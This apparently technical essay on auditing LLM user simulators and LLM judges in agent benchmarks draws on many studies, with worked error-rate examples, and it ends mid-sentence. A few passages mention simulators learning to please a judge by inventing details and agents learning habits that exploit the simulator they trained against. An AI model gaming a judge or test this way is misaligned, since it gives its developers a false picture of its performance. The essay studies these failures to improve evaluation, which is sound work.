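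Running the judge twice on the same turns shows how unstable its verdicts are. If each verdict has a 1% chance of being reversed, the two runs will disagree on about 2% of turns. If the reversals were independent, taking the majority of three runs would reduce the share of wrong verdicts from 1% to about 0.03%.

Repeated votes from the same judge model often aren't independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, votes within juries made up of the same Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. By the formula for correlated judges, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes. The MiniMax juries had correlations of about 0.7, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.3. Repeated runs can make the verdict on a borderline reply more stable, but a judge that has misread Dana's script will usually misread it again.

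## When a simulator follows its script but not the real world

Suppose the script for Dana's simulated shop allows returns within 30 days, but the real shop allows only 14. A simulator that accepts her kettle after three weeks follows the script, so a judge that checks its responses against the script will pass it. But an agent trained in this simulated shop will learn to promise refunds that the real shop won't give.

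Scripts also leave some behavior unspecified. Dana's script doesn't cover what she does if the assistant misunderstands her three times in a row. She could patiently repeat herself or leave angrily, and a judge has no reason to flag either, even if most real customers would leave. A simulator with both problems could still have an error rate of zero.

Developers need evidence from outside the script to find such problems. The simulated Cairo in *Memphis* is a useful example because its developers had a record of what happened in the real city.

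### A simulated city with a real counterpart

In October 2026, Ahmed and Khalil had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo over chat. The model had five short shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it built two. Ahmed and Khalil then turned the record of that attempt into a simulation of the first two shifts, in which GPT-6.1 Sol also plays the workers, the shops and everyone else. An agent's score is the number of working lamps it delivers by the deadline.

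The simulator's file of facts contains what the real workers saw, such as the five folding stands one shop had in stock. If an agent may ask about something the workers didn't see, a program draws a plausible value at random before each trial.

In early trials, a gap in the script led to different outcomes, neither of which contradicted it. In one trial, 14 finished lamps never reached the client because the simulated workers couldn't find the address without going online. In another, the workers had no trouble finding it. Ahmed and Khalil solved the problem by adding one fact, that the address is on an ordinary street next to a named mall.

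The simulator also tended to make the agent's task easy. When it had to invent mistakes by the workers, all nine were late reports or detours of a few minutes, whereas the real workers had misread instructions and taken wrong turns. A program now decides at random when a worker makes a mistake and what kind, based on the rates in the real chats.

### How far errors can move a score

Ahmed and Khalil prove a limit on how much a simulator's errors can change an agent's average score:

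difference in average score ≤ R × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H)

R is the highest possible score, H is the number of steps in a trial, and each ε is the simulator's average error at that step. The error is the largest difference between any event's probability in the real city and its probability in the simulated one. If a shop has a lamp stand 60% of the time in reality and 70% of the time in the simulation, and nothing else differs, the error is 0.1.

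The limit follows from a thought experiment in which the agent runs in both cities at once and the outcomes are kept the same whenever possible. Until an outcome differs, the agent sees the same things in both cities and acts the same way. At each step, the chance that the two runs separate is ε. The chance that they ever separate is therefore at most the sum of these chances over all steps, and once they do, the scores can differ by at most R.

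Small errors at each step can add up to a large difference in average scores. With a maximum of 20 lamps, 200 steps and an error of 0.1% per step, the average scores could differ by up to four lamps. Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate the error at each step, so they can't calculate this limit for Memphis.

The formula is more useful for showing which errors matter. It averages over the situations that this agent would reach in the real city, so a mistake about a district the agent never visits doesn't affect the average. The same simulator can therefore be accurate for one agent and inaccurate for another.

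Ahmed and Khalil divide the error at each step into three sources:

| Source of error | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator departs from the facts it has | A technician refuses work that the file allows | Audit the trial against the file |
| The developers estimated something poorly from what the workers saw | The rate of late technicians comes from five promises | Compare the simulation with the real record, and collect more observations |
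| The workers never observed the situation | A program made up a shop's stock | Observe more of the city |

An audit against the file can detect only departures from the given facts. Better estimates of real-world rates often require much more data. In the real attempt, technicians missed 3 of 5 promised times, which gives a 90% interval of 27% to 85% for the true rate. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take about 65 promises, or 13 real attempts with five promises each.

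Ahmed and Khalil also estimated how often the trials involved situations that the workers had never observed. Of the log entries that named a business, 75% named only businesses from the real attempt in trials where the agent got a hint, compared with 67% in trials without one. These percentages overstate what the developers knew, because the file's entries for those businesses contain 59 made-up values.

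### The technicians who were never late

A separate instance of Claude Opus 5.5 audited every trial. It read all of the simulator's inputs and outputs, as well as the agent's transcript, and looked for anything outside the agent's control that had changed the number of lamps. In the final ten trials with GPT-6.1 Sol as the agent, it judged seven fair, two mostly fair and one partly fair. Nearly everything it checked, including prices and ride times, matched the file.

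The file contained a mistake. Agents need technicians to wire the lights, and Ahmed and Khalil intended every simulated technician to be late as often as real ones are. But in the file, only one technician, on the other side of the city, was ever late. The technicians who did the wiring in the trials kept all 20 of their promises. They did exactly what the file described, so the auditor had nothing to flag.

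Ahmed and Khalil discovered this by comparing how often eight kinds of setback occurred in the simulation and in the real chats. Three of the comparisons were:

| Setback | Real attempt | Final ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| A technician or shop misses a promised wiring time | 3 of 5 | 6 of 26 |
| A long car ride takes longer than the app estimated | 4 of 6 | 44 of 44 |
| A worker's first request for an item fails | about 12 of 19 | 289 of 348 |

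The overall rate of missed wiring times would not have exposed the mistake, because its 90% interval in the simulation, 13% to 39%, overlaps with the real one. But all six simulated misses came from a shop that offered to do the wiring and withdrew within the hour. The technicians who did the work missed none of their 20 promised times, which gives an interval of about 0% to 13%, well below the real range.

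Overlapping intervals are also weak evidence of agreement when there are few real cases. The real workers powered up only two lights, and neither had faulty wiring, so the interval for the real rate of wiring failures extends to 63% and would overlap with that of a simulation in which half of all wiring failed.

To estimate the damage, Ahmed and Khalil replayed the trials in which the agent had a hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them. With delays of 30 to 60 minutes, the agent would have lost an average of 0.04 lamps per trial, because it usually had the lights wired days before the workers collected them. With delays of about two hours on the day of collection, it would have lost 1.2 to 2.3 lamps out of an average of 9.2.

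The lower estimate may be optimistic. Ahmed and Khalil could measure only one of the three real delays, and the others ended in a broken promise and a wait of several days. The late rides and failed requests bias the estimate in the opposite direction because they make the simulation harder than the real city. Nobody has estimated their effect, so the direction of the overall error is unknown.

### Checking the auditor

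Ahmed and Khalil also reviewed four of the audits by hand. These contained 19 findings:

| What the auditor reported | Findings | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| An inconsistency, such as money that didn't match the records | 12 | All correct |
| Something easier than in reality | 6 | 1 correct, 5 not errors |
| Something harder than in reality | 1 | Correct, but the auditor's view of its effect was speculative |

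Four of the five rejected findings claimed that a worker's mistake had caused too little delay. For two of them, the reviewer found delays of 2 to 8 minutes, within the range of the real record. In the fifth, the client brought finished lamps back to the door for the workers to check, which the reviewer thought a cooperative person might do.

In the finding where the simulation was harder than reality, a technician refused three times to take on more work, although the file allowed it. The auditor gave a 45% chance that this had lowered the score. The reviewer pointed out that more lights would have been useless without more stands to hold them.

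The auditor was reliable when it compared records with each other, but much less reliable when it judged how easy things would be in real life. Six findings are too few to measure the difference precisely. The auditor also judged that the five rejected ones had almost certainly not affected a score. Because the review started from the auditor's findings, it gives better evidence about false alarms than about missed errors.

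The reviewer did notice a design problem. The simulated workers can't find a shop that isn't in the file, however long they search. Real workers might find one, so a persistent agent could do better in Cairo than in Memphis.

### How real users differ

Memphis has only one real attempt for comparison. With simulated customers, researchers can ask many people to do the same tasks.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, three groups of people played the customers in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers compared them with each simulator on an index from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores: communication style, sharing of information, clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate, and ratings of the agent. For each measure of behavior, such as the share of polite messages, the score is:

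100 × 2 × (the smaller value) / (the sum of both values)

GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. It scored even lower, about 7, on short messages, because 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

The best of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, so 92.7 is a more realistic target than 100.

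Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start and stay cooperative when the agent made mistakes. The gap may be even larger with real customers, who are not screened. GPT-5 screened the human conversations, and the researchers removed those in which people seemed to play their roles badly.

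The researchers also compared people's ratings of the agent with GPT-5.1's ratings of the same conversations. GPT-5.1's average was 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. Model judges are usually lenient, but GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

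More detailed instructions didn't close the gap. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Training can help more. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a small model trained to simulate users scored 94.0 on a different index of behavioral fidelity, while Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6. The two indexes measure different things, so the trained model isn't necessarily as realistic as the people who scored 92.7 on the other index.

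### One simulator for many kinds of people

An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, a GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

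The researchers then had people from four countries do 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, so its average success rate with the simulator was 50%. The last column shows how far the human and simulated success rates were apart at each level, on average:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap, in points |
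|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, ages 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, ages 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, ages 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulator's overall success rate was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, although the study had only 22 older speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not significant.

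A correct average can also hide errors that cancel out. With American participants overall, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks that it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time. Some of the gap between simulated and real results would appear even with a perfect simulator, because with only five runs, some tasks landed in the hardest level through bad luck. The agent would probably do better on those tasks in a second set of runs. But this luck can't easily explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

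Simulated users can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. Human users were more often responsible, for instance because they were ambiguous or followed only part of the instructions. Developers who saw only the simulated failures would have less reason to improve how the agent handles unclear requests.

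Changing the prompt had mixed effects here too. Telling the simulator to be less polite brought its results closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants but further from those of Standard American English speakers. Giving it a Kenyan name and location made its results less like those of Kenyan participants.

### Do simulators give agents the right ratings?

One way to test a simulator's realism is to compare the ratings agents get from simulated and real users. *SimulatorArena* does this with 909 conversations in which people used nine AI assistants for math tutoring or writing documents. The researchers divided each task's conversations into 27 groups, by assistant and by difficulty or document type, and calculated the rank correlation between people's average ratings and GPT-4o's ratings of simulated conversations. A correlation of 1 means that both put the groups in the same order.

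With a basic prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each user, including details such as message length and how often the person asked for clarification, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with more than $5 for a human one.

The remaining disagreement comes from both the simulator and the rater. When GPT-4o rated the human conversations, its correlations with people's ratings were 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Replacing the people with simulators therefore reduced accuracy slightly in tutoring but much more in document writing.

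These correlations may be higher than developers could expect with new users, because the researchers extracted the profiles from the same human conversations they used for comparison. For documents, people also gave similar ratings to all the assistants except the two weak Phi-3 models. Much of the correlation there could come from recognizing that those two were worse, which is easier than ranking assistants of similar quality.

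A good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) describes two simulators that both rank two agents correctly, although only one produces scores close to those from real users. If people succeed with two agents 50% and 60% of the time, a simulator that reports 80% and 90% ranks them correctly but would badly mislead a company deciding whether either is ready for customers.

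### A deliberately bad assistant

A simulator may imitate users well with the assistant it was designed around but react unrealistically to a different one. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, tested for this by building a good and a bad shopping assistant. The bad one misinterpreted keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and had a worse search engine. In 4,146 conversations, 897 people shopped for clothes without knowing which assistant they had. The rate of reported frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, while satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

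Meshi and colleagues built some simulators only from human conversations with a good assistant, then paired them with a bad one. A simulator passes this test, which they call counterfactual validation, if its behavior changes in a similar way to people's. In *ConvApparel*, a summary of the results, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the simulators built from conversations became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations. A simulator given only a prompt mostly stayed polite and patient.

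The prompt told the simulator to quit if it felt "overly annoyed". A judge would have trouble finding a breach of that instruction, because the script didn't specify what should annoy the customer. Comparison with the human conversations showed that the simulated customer was too patient.

A simulator can pass this test and still be distinguishable from people. A classifier trained to tell simulated conversations from human ones caught nearly all the simulated ones, partly because their grammar was perfect. The size of the simulators' reactions is also uncertain. When Meshi and colleagues had a language model rate the human conversations, its ratings exaggerated the difference between the good and bad assistants, and they could do the same for simulated conversations.

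### Training an assistant and giving it to people

Developers who train an assistant with a simulator can test the simulator by how well the assistant then helps real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after training on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

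They then had 283 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn:

| Comparison | Win rate of the assistant named first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the simulator based on human messages vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
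| Trained with the simulator based on human messages vs. trained with the role-playing one | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

The scores during training did not show that the role-playing simulator was useless for this purpose. When that simulator played the user, judge models gave the untrained assistant 68.5 points out of 100 and the trained one 88.5. With the simulator based on human messages, the same trained assistant scored only 72.9. The assistant trained on human-like messages did well with both simulators, scoring 88.7 and 82.5.

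Testing an assistant with a simulator it didn't train on is therefore an easy way to find gains that may not carry over to people. The test is most informative if the new simulator is built from separate human data, because two role-playing models may be unrealistic in the same ways.

The study's scope is narrow, since its participants did only writing tasks and the assistant had only three billion parameters. It also measures whether a simulator is useful for training, not whether its scores are accurate. A simulator could rank finished agents well and still have habits that an agent would learn to exploit during training.

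### Testing the tests of realism

Realism measures, like judges, can miss errors. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested such measures by introducing ten faults, one at a time, into simulated users who worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games. For example, the simulated user might pursue the wrong goal, switch languages, accept broken work or favor one agent. A set of measures detected a fault if at least one of its scores reliably fell.

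The measures adapted from *SimulatorArena* detected six of the ten faults, and those adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. Some overall scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work. None of the four existing sets of measures detected favoritism, although it changed the agents' ranks.

Zhou and colleagues' measures detected all ten faults, but this is less impressive because the team designed both the faults and the measures. The older measures, built for other kinds of tasks, were also at a disadvantage. Still, the results show that a simulator can have important faults despite a high realism score.

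Zhou and colleagues compared six simulators and found that none was best at everything. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* produced the ranking of agents closest to a reference ranking, but their own simulator matched real users' behavior better.

### When an imperfect simulator is good enough

A simulator can be unrealistic and still be useful for comparing agents. If it makes every agent's score 10 points too high, the differences between agents will still be correct. Developers can also test every agent with the same simulated customers and repeat the test after each change. People are harder to hold constant. In *SimulatorArena*, when two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of cases.

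This defense assumes that the simulator helps all the agents equally. Suppose one agent rarely asks questions and gains 14 points when simulated customers volunteer their details. Another asks good questions and gains 4. If the first is 5 points worse with real customers, it will look 5 points better in the simulation. Running more simulated conversations won't correct this ranking, but it will make developers more confident in it.

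One comparison in Memphis probably holds despite its simulator's errors, but another may not. In the first, the hint raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average from 1.0 lamp to 9.2. Even if the agent lost 2.3 lamps to late technicians in the trials with the hint, most of that improvement would remain.

The comparison between agents is less reliable. With the hint, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered twice as many lamps as Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged 4.6. Without the hint, Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better than GPT-6.1 Sol, with 2.2 lamps. Ahmed and Khalil had developed both the simulator and the hint using GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 also dealt more often with businesses that the real workers had never visited, so its score depended more on made-up facts.

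The simulator, including its model and prompt, also has to stay the same throughout the comparison. The defense is much weaker if one of the agents trained against that simulator, because that agent may have learned habits that work only with it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends that developers compare agents broadly with simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulator isn't good enough for that comparison, however closely it followed its script.

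## Using and reporting the result

When the judge flags a conversation, developers have to decide whether it still counts toward the agent's score. They have four main options:

| Option | Benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the conversation | Cheap and simple | The remaining tasks may be easier than the original set |
| Run it again from the start | Every task still counts | The agent gets another chance to avoid its own mistakes |
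| Repair the faulty reply before the agent sees it | The agent's earlier mistakes stay in the conversation | The repair may introduce a new error |
| Keep it and report it separately | Nothing disappears from the results | The main score still includes simulator errors |

### How discarding conversations changes the score

Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy and 100 hard tasks. With an error-free simulated customer, it would complete 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, or 65% overall. The simulator makes an error in 10% of the easy conversations and 50% of the hard ones, perhaps because the hard tasks have longer scripts. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the judge finds every error and the agent fails every conversation that contains one.

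| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Conversations without a simulator error | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Successes | 81 | 20 | 101 |

If the developers keep every conversation, the agent scores 101 out of 200, or 50.5%, which is too low. If they discard the flagged conversations, it scores 101 out of 140, or 72%, which is too high because most of the discarded tasks were hard. They can get the correct 65%, on average, by rerunning each flagged task until the simulator gets it right. They can also get it by calculating the success rate separately for easy and hard tasks and averaging the two.

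Neither remedy works if the simulator tends to make errors when the agent does. This can easily happen. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, the simulated user made far more mistakes when the agent was less informative.

Suppose the agent confuses the customer early in 40 of 100 equally difficult conversations. It would succeed in 90% of the other 60 but in only 20% of these 40, for a true score of 62%. The simulator makes errors only when the agent has confused it, in half of the 40 conversations. Discarding those 20 leaves 80 conversations with 58 successes, or 72.5%. Rerunning them also gives 72.5% on average, because the agent may not repeat its confusing mistake in a new conversation. To keep that mistake in the results, developers have to go back to the simulator's faulty reply and replace only that reply.

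The bias is worse if developers check only the failed conversations. Rerunning some of these can only raise the score, while successes caused by simulator errors still count.

Developers who aren't sure how to treat flagged conversations can report a range. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the judge flagged 60 conversations. The agent scores 50.5% if all 60 count as failures and 80.5% if all 60 count as successes. If the ranges for two agents don't overlap, how developers treat the flagged conversations can't change which agent scored higher.

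### Repairs and reruns in a test with health records

Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025) used both repairs and reruns in *From Conversation to Query Execution*. In their 366 tasks, an agent searches a database to answer a user's questions about hospital patients. Gemini-2.0-Flash plays the user, starting with a vague question and gradually adding details, such as a restriction to patients admitted in the past 90 days.

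A model checks each reply by the simulated user against the instructions. If it rejects the reply, another model call rewrites it, and the checker checks the new version. After the conversation, a judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, reads all of it. If the judge finds an error by the simulated user, the task restarts, whether or not the agent succeeded. The checker and the rewriter also get a description of the error so that they can prevent it next time.

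Many errors still reached the judge. These were the reasons for the reruns:

| Error by the simulated user | Share of reruns |
|---|---|
| Omitted a condition | 41.8% |
| Ended the conversation too early | 19.5% |
| Did something that wasn't in its instructions | 15.6% |
| Broke a style rule, for instance by revealing all its goals at once | 15.4% |
| Other errors, such as leaking information | 7.7% |

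Correcting one error sometimes introduced another. Lee and colleagues explain that the simulator often couldn't follow all its rules at once, and they expect stronger models to do better. Some of the rules are also hard to satisfy together. The simulated user must mention every condition before it leaves but must not reveal them all together, so a rewrite that adds a forgotten condition can easily reveal too much.

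Lee and colleagues inspected 100 conversations by hand. The judge had wrongly rejected 10% and missed small deviations in 9%, such as a user who left without asking the agent to double-check its answer. They state that wrong rejections don't affect the agents' scores, because rejected conversations are only rerun.

That is true only if the judge wrongly rejects successes and failures equally often, and one of the paper's examples suggests it doesn't. The judge can see the correct database query, but the simulated user can't. If the user asks about "hypertension" and the correct query requires specific diagnosis codes, the judge may count the user's imprecision as an error. An agent is more likely to fail that conversation than an average one, so rerunning it would tend to raise the agent's score.

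### When the judge stops being an independent check

Once developers have used a judge to filter conversations, they can't use the same judge to show that the remaining ones are good. In the running example, the judge flagged 20 of 1,000 turns and caught 8 of the 20 errors. If the developers remove the flagged turns, 12 errors remain in 980 turns, or 1.2%. The judge would report an error rate of 0% for these turns because it has already passed all of them.

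Training a simulator to score well with the judge also tends to leave the errors that the judge is bad at finding. Suppose a simulator gives a wrong order number in 5% of replies and invents a detail in another 5%. The judge catches 90% of the wrong numbers and 50% of the invented details, and raises no false alarms. It flags 7% of replies when 10% contain errors, so its overall sensitivity is 70%.

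Training then eliminates the wrong order numbers but not the invented details. The judge now flags 2.5% of replies, although the true error rate is 5%. Correcting for the old sensitivity of 70% gives 3.6%, which is still too low because the judge catches only 50% of the remaining errors. The simulator may also learn to invent more details if the judge tends to reward them.

People can lose their independence too. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta checks agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Auditors measured the accuracy of both the judge and the human reviewers. Eventually, the reviewers and auditors agreed on every label. Luo and Gao concluded that the reviewers' accuracy had become impossible to measure, not that it was perfect.

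Developers who filter or train with a judge therefore need fresh labels for what remains, from people or running code.

### Whether the simulator changes the conclusion

One way to find out whether a simulator's errors change the conclusion about an agent is to have another model play the user. The researchers behind *AppWorld-UL*, which tests whether agents ask for help with tasks in everyday apps, did this with one agent based on GPT-5.5:

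| Model playing the user | Tasks the agent completed after asking every necessary question |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.8% |

The researchers call the simulator stable because the standard deviation of these scores is only 2.2 points. However, the highest and lowest scores are 5.3 points apart, and some agents in the benchmark differ by less than that. For example, the GPT-5.5 agent beat the GLM 5.1 agent by 2.9 points with GPT-5.5 as the user. Claude Opus 4.7's 6.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 looks more reliable.

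The ranking may still hold if changing the simulator affects every agent equally, but testing only one agent can't show whether it does. Developers should run at least two agents with each simulator and check whether the difference between the agents stays the same.

*AppWorld-UL* also gives its simulated user little freedom. The user has a short list of questions and answers and deflects any question not on it. The model behind a simulator probably matters more when the user can steer the conversation. In *Lost in Simulation*, an agent's score changed by nearly nine points when one Claude model replaced another as the customer.

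Some of the 5.3 points may also be chance, because the agent's own output varies from run to run. Developers can measure this variation by rerunning the same agent with the same simulator. Luo and Gao require such reruns before a simulator is released, and say the agent's results should not "materially move" between them. They also require simulated customers to express everything the original customer wanted and nothing more, stay in character, and write understandable messages.

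Luo and Gao don't give a threshold for this, so developers have to choose one based on the differences they want to detect. If an unchanged agent's score varies by four points between runs, a three-point gain after an update is weak evidence of improvement. Stability doesn't show that a simulator is accurate, though. If Dana gives away her order number in every first message, the results may be very stable.

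The health-records test shows how much results can vary between runs of the same task. Lee and colleagues ran each task five times. On the tasks where the user adds conditions step by step, the best agent, o4-mini, succeeded in 81.3% of runs. It completed 96.5% of these tasks at least once but only 57.7% all five times. They attribute the variation entirely to the simulated user, because they set the agent's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. But they also describe the agent's web search results as variable, so the simulated user may not be the only cause.

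### Clean audits and large shifts

Agents' scores sometimes shift even when the judge finds almost nothing wrong with the simulator. In *REALCLI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 101 command-line tasks. Each agent did every task both with complete instructions at the start and with a user simulated by GLM-5.3, which revealed the requirements gradually, changed some of them and corrected the agent.

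The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, graded how well the agents worked with the user and separately checked the simulator. If a simulator error spoiled part of the grading, the judge still gave a grade but marked it as contaminated. This is an example of keeping flagged results and reporting them separately.

The judge found no harmful deviation by the simulator in 98.0% of the audited runs. Yet some agents did much better with the simulated user and others much worse. These two used Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents:

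| Agent | Change in success rate with the simulated user | Runs with no harmful deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +8.9 points | 99.0% |
| Hy3 | −7.9 points | 97.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the difference comes mainly from the agents. In their account, Kimi K3 added late requests to one lasting set of requirements, while Hy3 handled them as separate jobs and lost track of the full set.

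Chance could explain either shift on its own. Across 11 models in Claude Code, 36.5% of tasks changed from failure to success or the reverse, and some of these changes would have happened between two identical runs. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as averages of three runs, but nearly all of the Claude Code scores are whole numbers out of 101, which suggests one run per task. In that case, chance could move one model's score by about 12 points in either direction:

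1.96 × √(0.365 / 101) ≈ 0.12

However, Kimi K3 also gained 11.9 and 7.9 points in two other agent programs, and Hy3 lost 10.9 and 7.9, so the pattern is probably real.

The audit rules out harmful deviations as the full explanation for Kimi K3's 8.9 points or Hy3's 7.9. A spoiled run can change only one result, so harmful deviations in 1% of Kimi K3's runs could account for only about 1 point. For Hy3, they could account for about 3 points.

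Other explanations remain possible. The judge may have missed some errors, and it was instructed to fail the simulator only for active faults that had really harmed the agent's understanding or progress, so the 98.0% isn't the share of runs without errors. A simulated user can also follow its script perfectly in a style that suits one agent better than another. Repeating the comparison with a different model as the user would test this. If Kimi K3 still gained and Hy3 still lost, Liu and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

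### Which versions of GPT-4o remain

Repeating an old audit requires the same judge, and for GPT-4o that will soon be impossible for most developers. OpenAI has offered several versions of the model through its API, the service that lets other programs use its models:

| Version | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Shutdown scheduled for October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Available until January 14, 2027 |
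| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Available until January 14, 2027 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Removed on February 17, 2026 |

The dates for the first and last versions come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and the May 2024 version is no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI announced the January date on October 14, 2026, and recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement. OpenAI normally promises six months' notice for generally available models, but it gave three in this case. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app, which is separate from the API, on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026).

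Simulators are retired in the same way. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, which simulate the patients in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* and in Shawon and colleagues' study of antidepressant advice, also shut down on January 14. Developers who want to test new agents on those patients will need another model to simulate them.

A paper that names its judge only as "GPT-4o" may not identify a single model. On its *GPT-4o* page, OpenAI explains that dated versions keep the model's behavior consistent, while the plain name "gpt-4o" points to whichever version OpenAI chooses. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* reported that the company had moved that name from the May 2024 version to a newer one. Two audits with identical settings could therefore have used different judges.

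### Replacing the judge

After a judge model is shut down, its old figures still describe its verdicts on one set of conversations. But developers can't compare them directly with a new judge's figures, because any difference could come from the judge or the simulator.

Developers can separate the two by running both judges on one fixed set of labelled replies. The set should include plenty of real errors, and the people who label it should not see either judge's verdicts. Both judges should first get the same prompt and information. If the new judge needs a different prompt, developers should write it using examples from outside the set, or the test will make the new judge look better than it is.

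Suppose the set contains 100 errors and 300 correct replies:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Correct replies flagged | 6 of 300 | 12 of 300 |
| Rate reported for a simulator with 2% errors | 3.2% | 5.6% |

The new judge is better overall, with a Youden's J of 0.81 instead of 0.58, but it makes the same simulator look much worse. Developers who changed the judge and the simulator at the same time might blame the new simulator for the difference. They should correct each judge's rate with that judge's sensitivity and specificity before comparing the rates.

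The totals can also hide new weaknesses. If the new judge caught only 55 of the 60 errors that the old judge caught, it missed 5 that the old one found. Developers should read these 5 to see whether they have something in common, such as a confusion between two orders. They should also have someone recheck the labels where the judges disagree, since those labels may be wrong.

Developers who saved the old judge's verdict on every reply can do all this after the shutdown by running only the new judge. Those who use GPT-4o and haven't saved its verdicts have until January 14 to collect them.

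Luo and Gao keep a fixed set labelled by experts for testing new versions of a judge. They also audit live conversations, because no fixed set can represent everything customers will do later. Meta's judge had been in use for over a year before its first such audit. Its J for detecting failures caused by the agent was −0.022, no better than guessing, although every component had looked acceptable by itself. Over several rounds of audits and changes, J rose to 0.550.

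### A reporting checklist

A report on a simulator audit should give:

- the exact versions, prompts and settings of the simulator, the judge and the agent, and the dates of the runs
- what the judge could read, including the script, earlier turns, tool results and stored records
- the definition of an error, and whether the rate counts claims, turns or conversations
- the number of scripts, runs per script and items checked, with the number the judge flagged or called undecidable
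- who labelled the calibration set, how they chose the items, and whether they saw the judge's verdicts
- the two-by-two table of the judge's verdicts against those labels
- the flagged rate, the corrected rate and an interval that allows for repeated runs of the same script
- how many conversations the developers discarded, reran or repaired, for each agent and level of difficulty, and the agents' scores with and without them
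- whether the same judge also filtered or trained the simulator
- how much the agents' scores changed in repeated runs and with another model as the simulator
- any comparison with real users or systems, or a statement that there was none

Publishing the conversations and the judge's verdicts lets other people check most of this themselves.

The running example shows how much a short claim can leave out. Its developers might write:

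> GPT-4o verified that our simulated customers are 98% accurate, and it agrees with human raters 97.6% of the time.

If the 1,000 turns came from 100 scripts, each run once with a single agent, an exact version would be:

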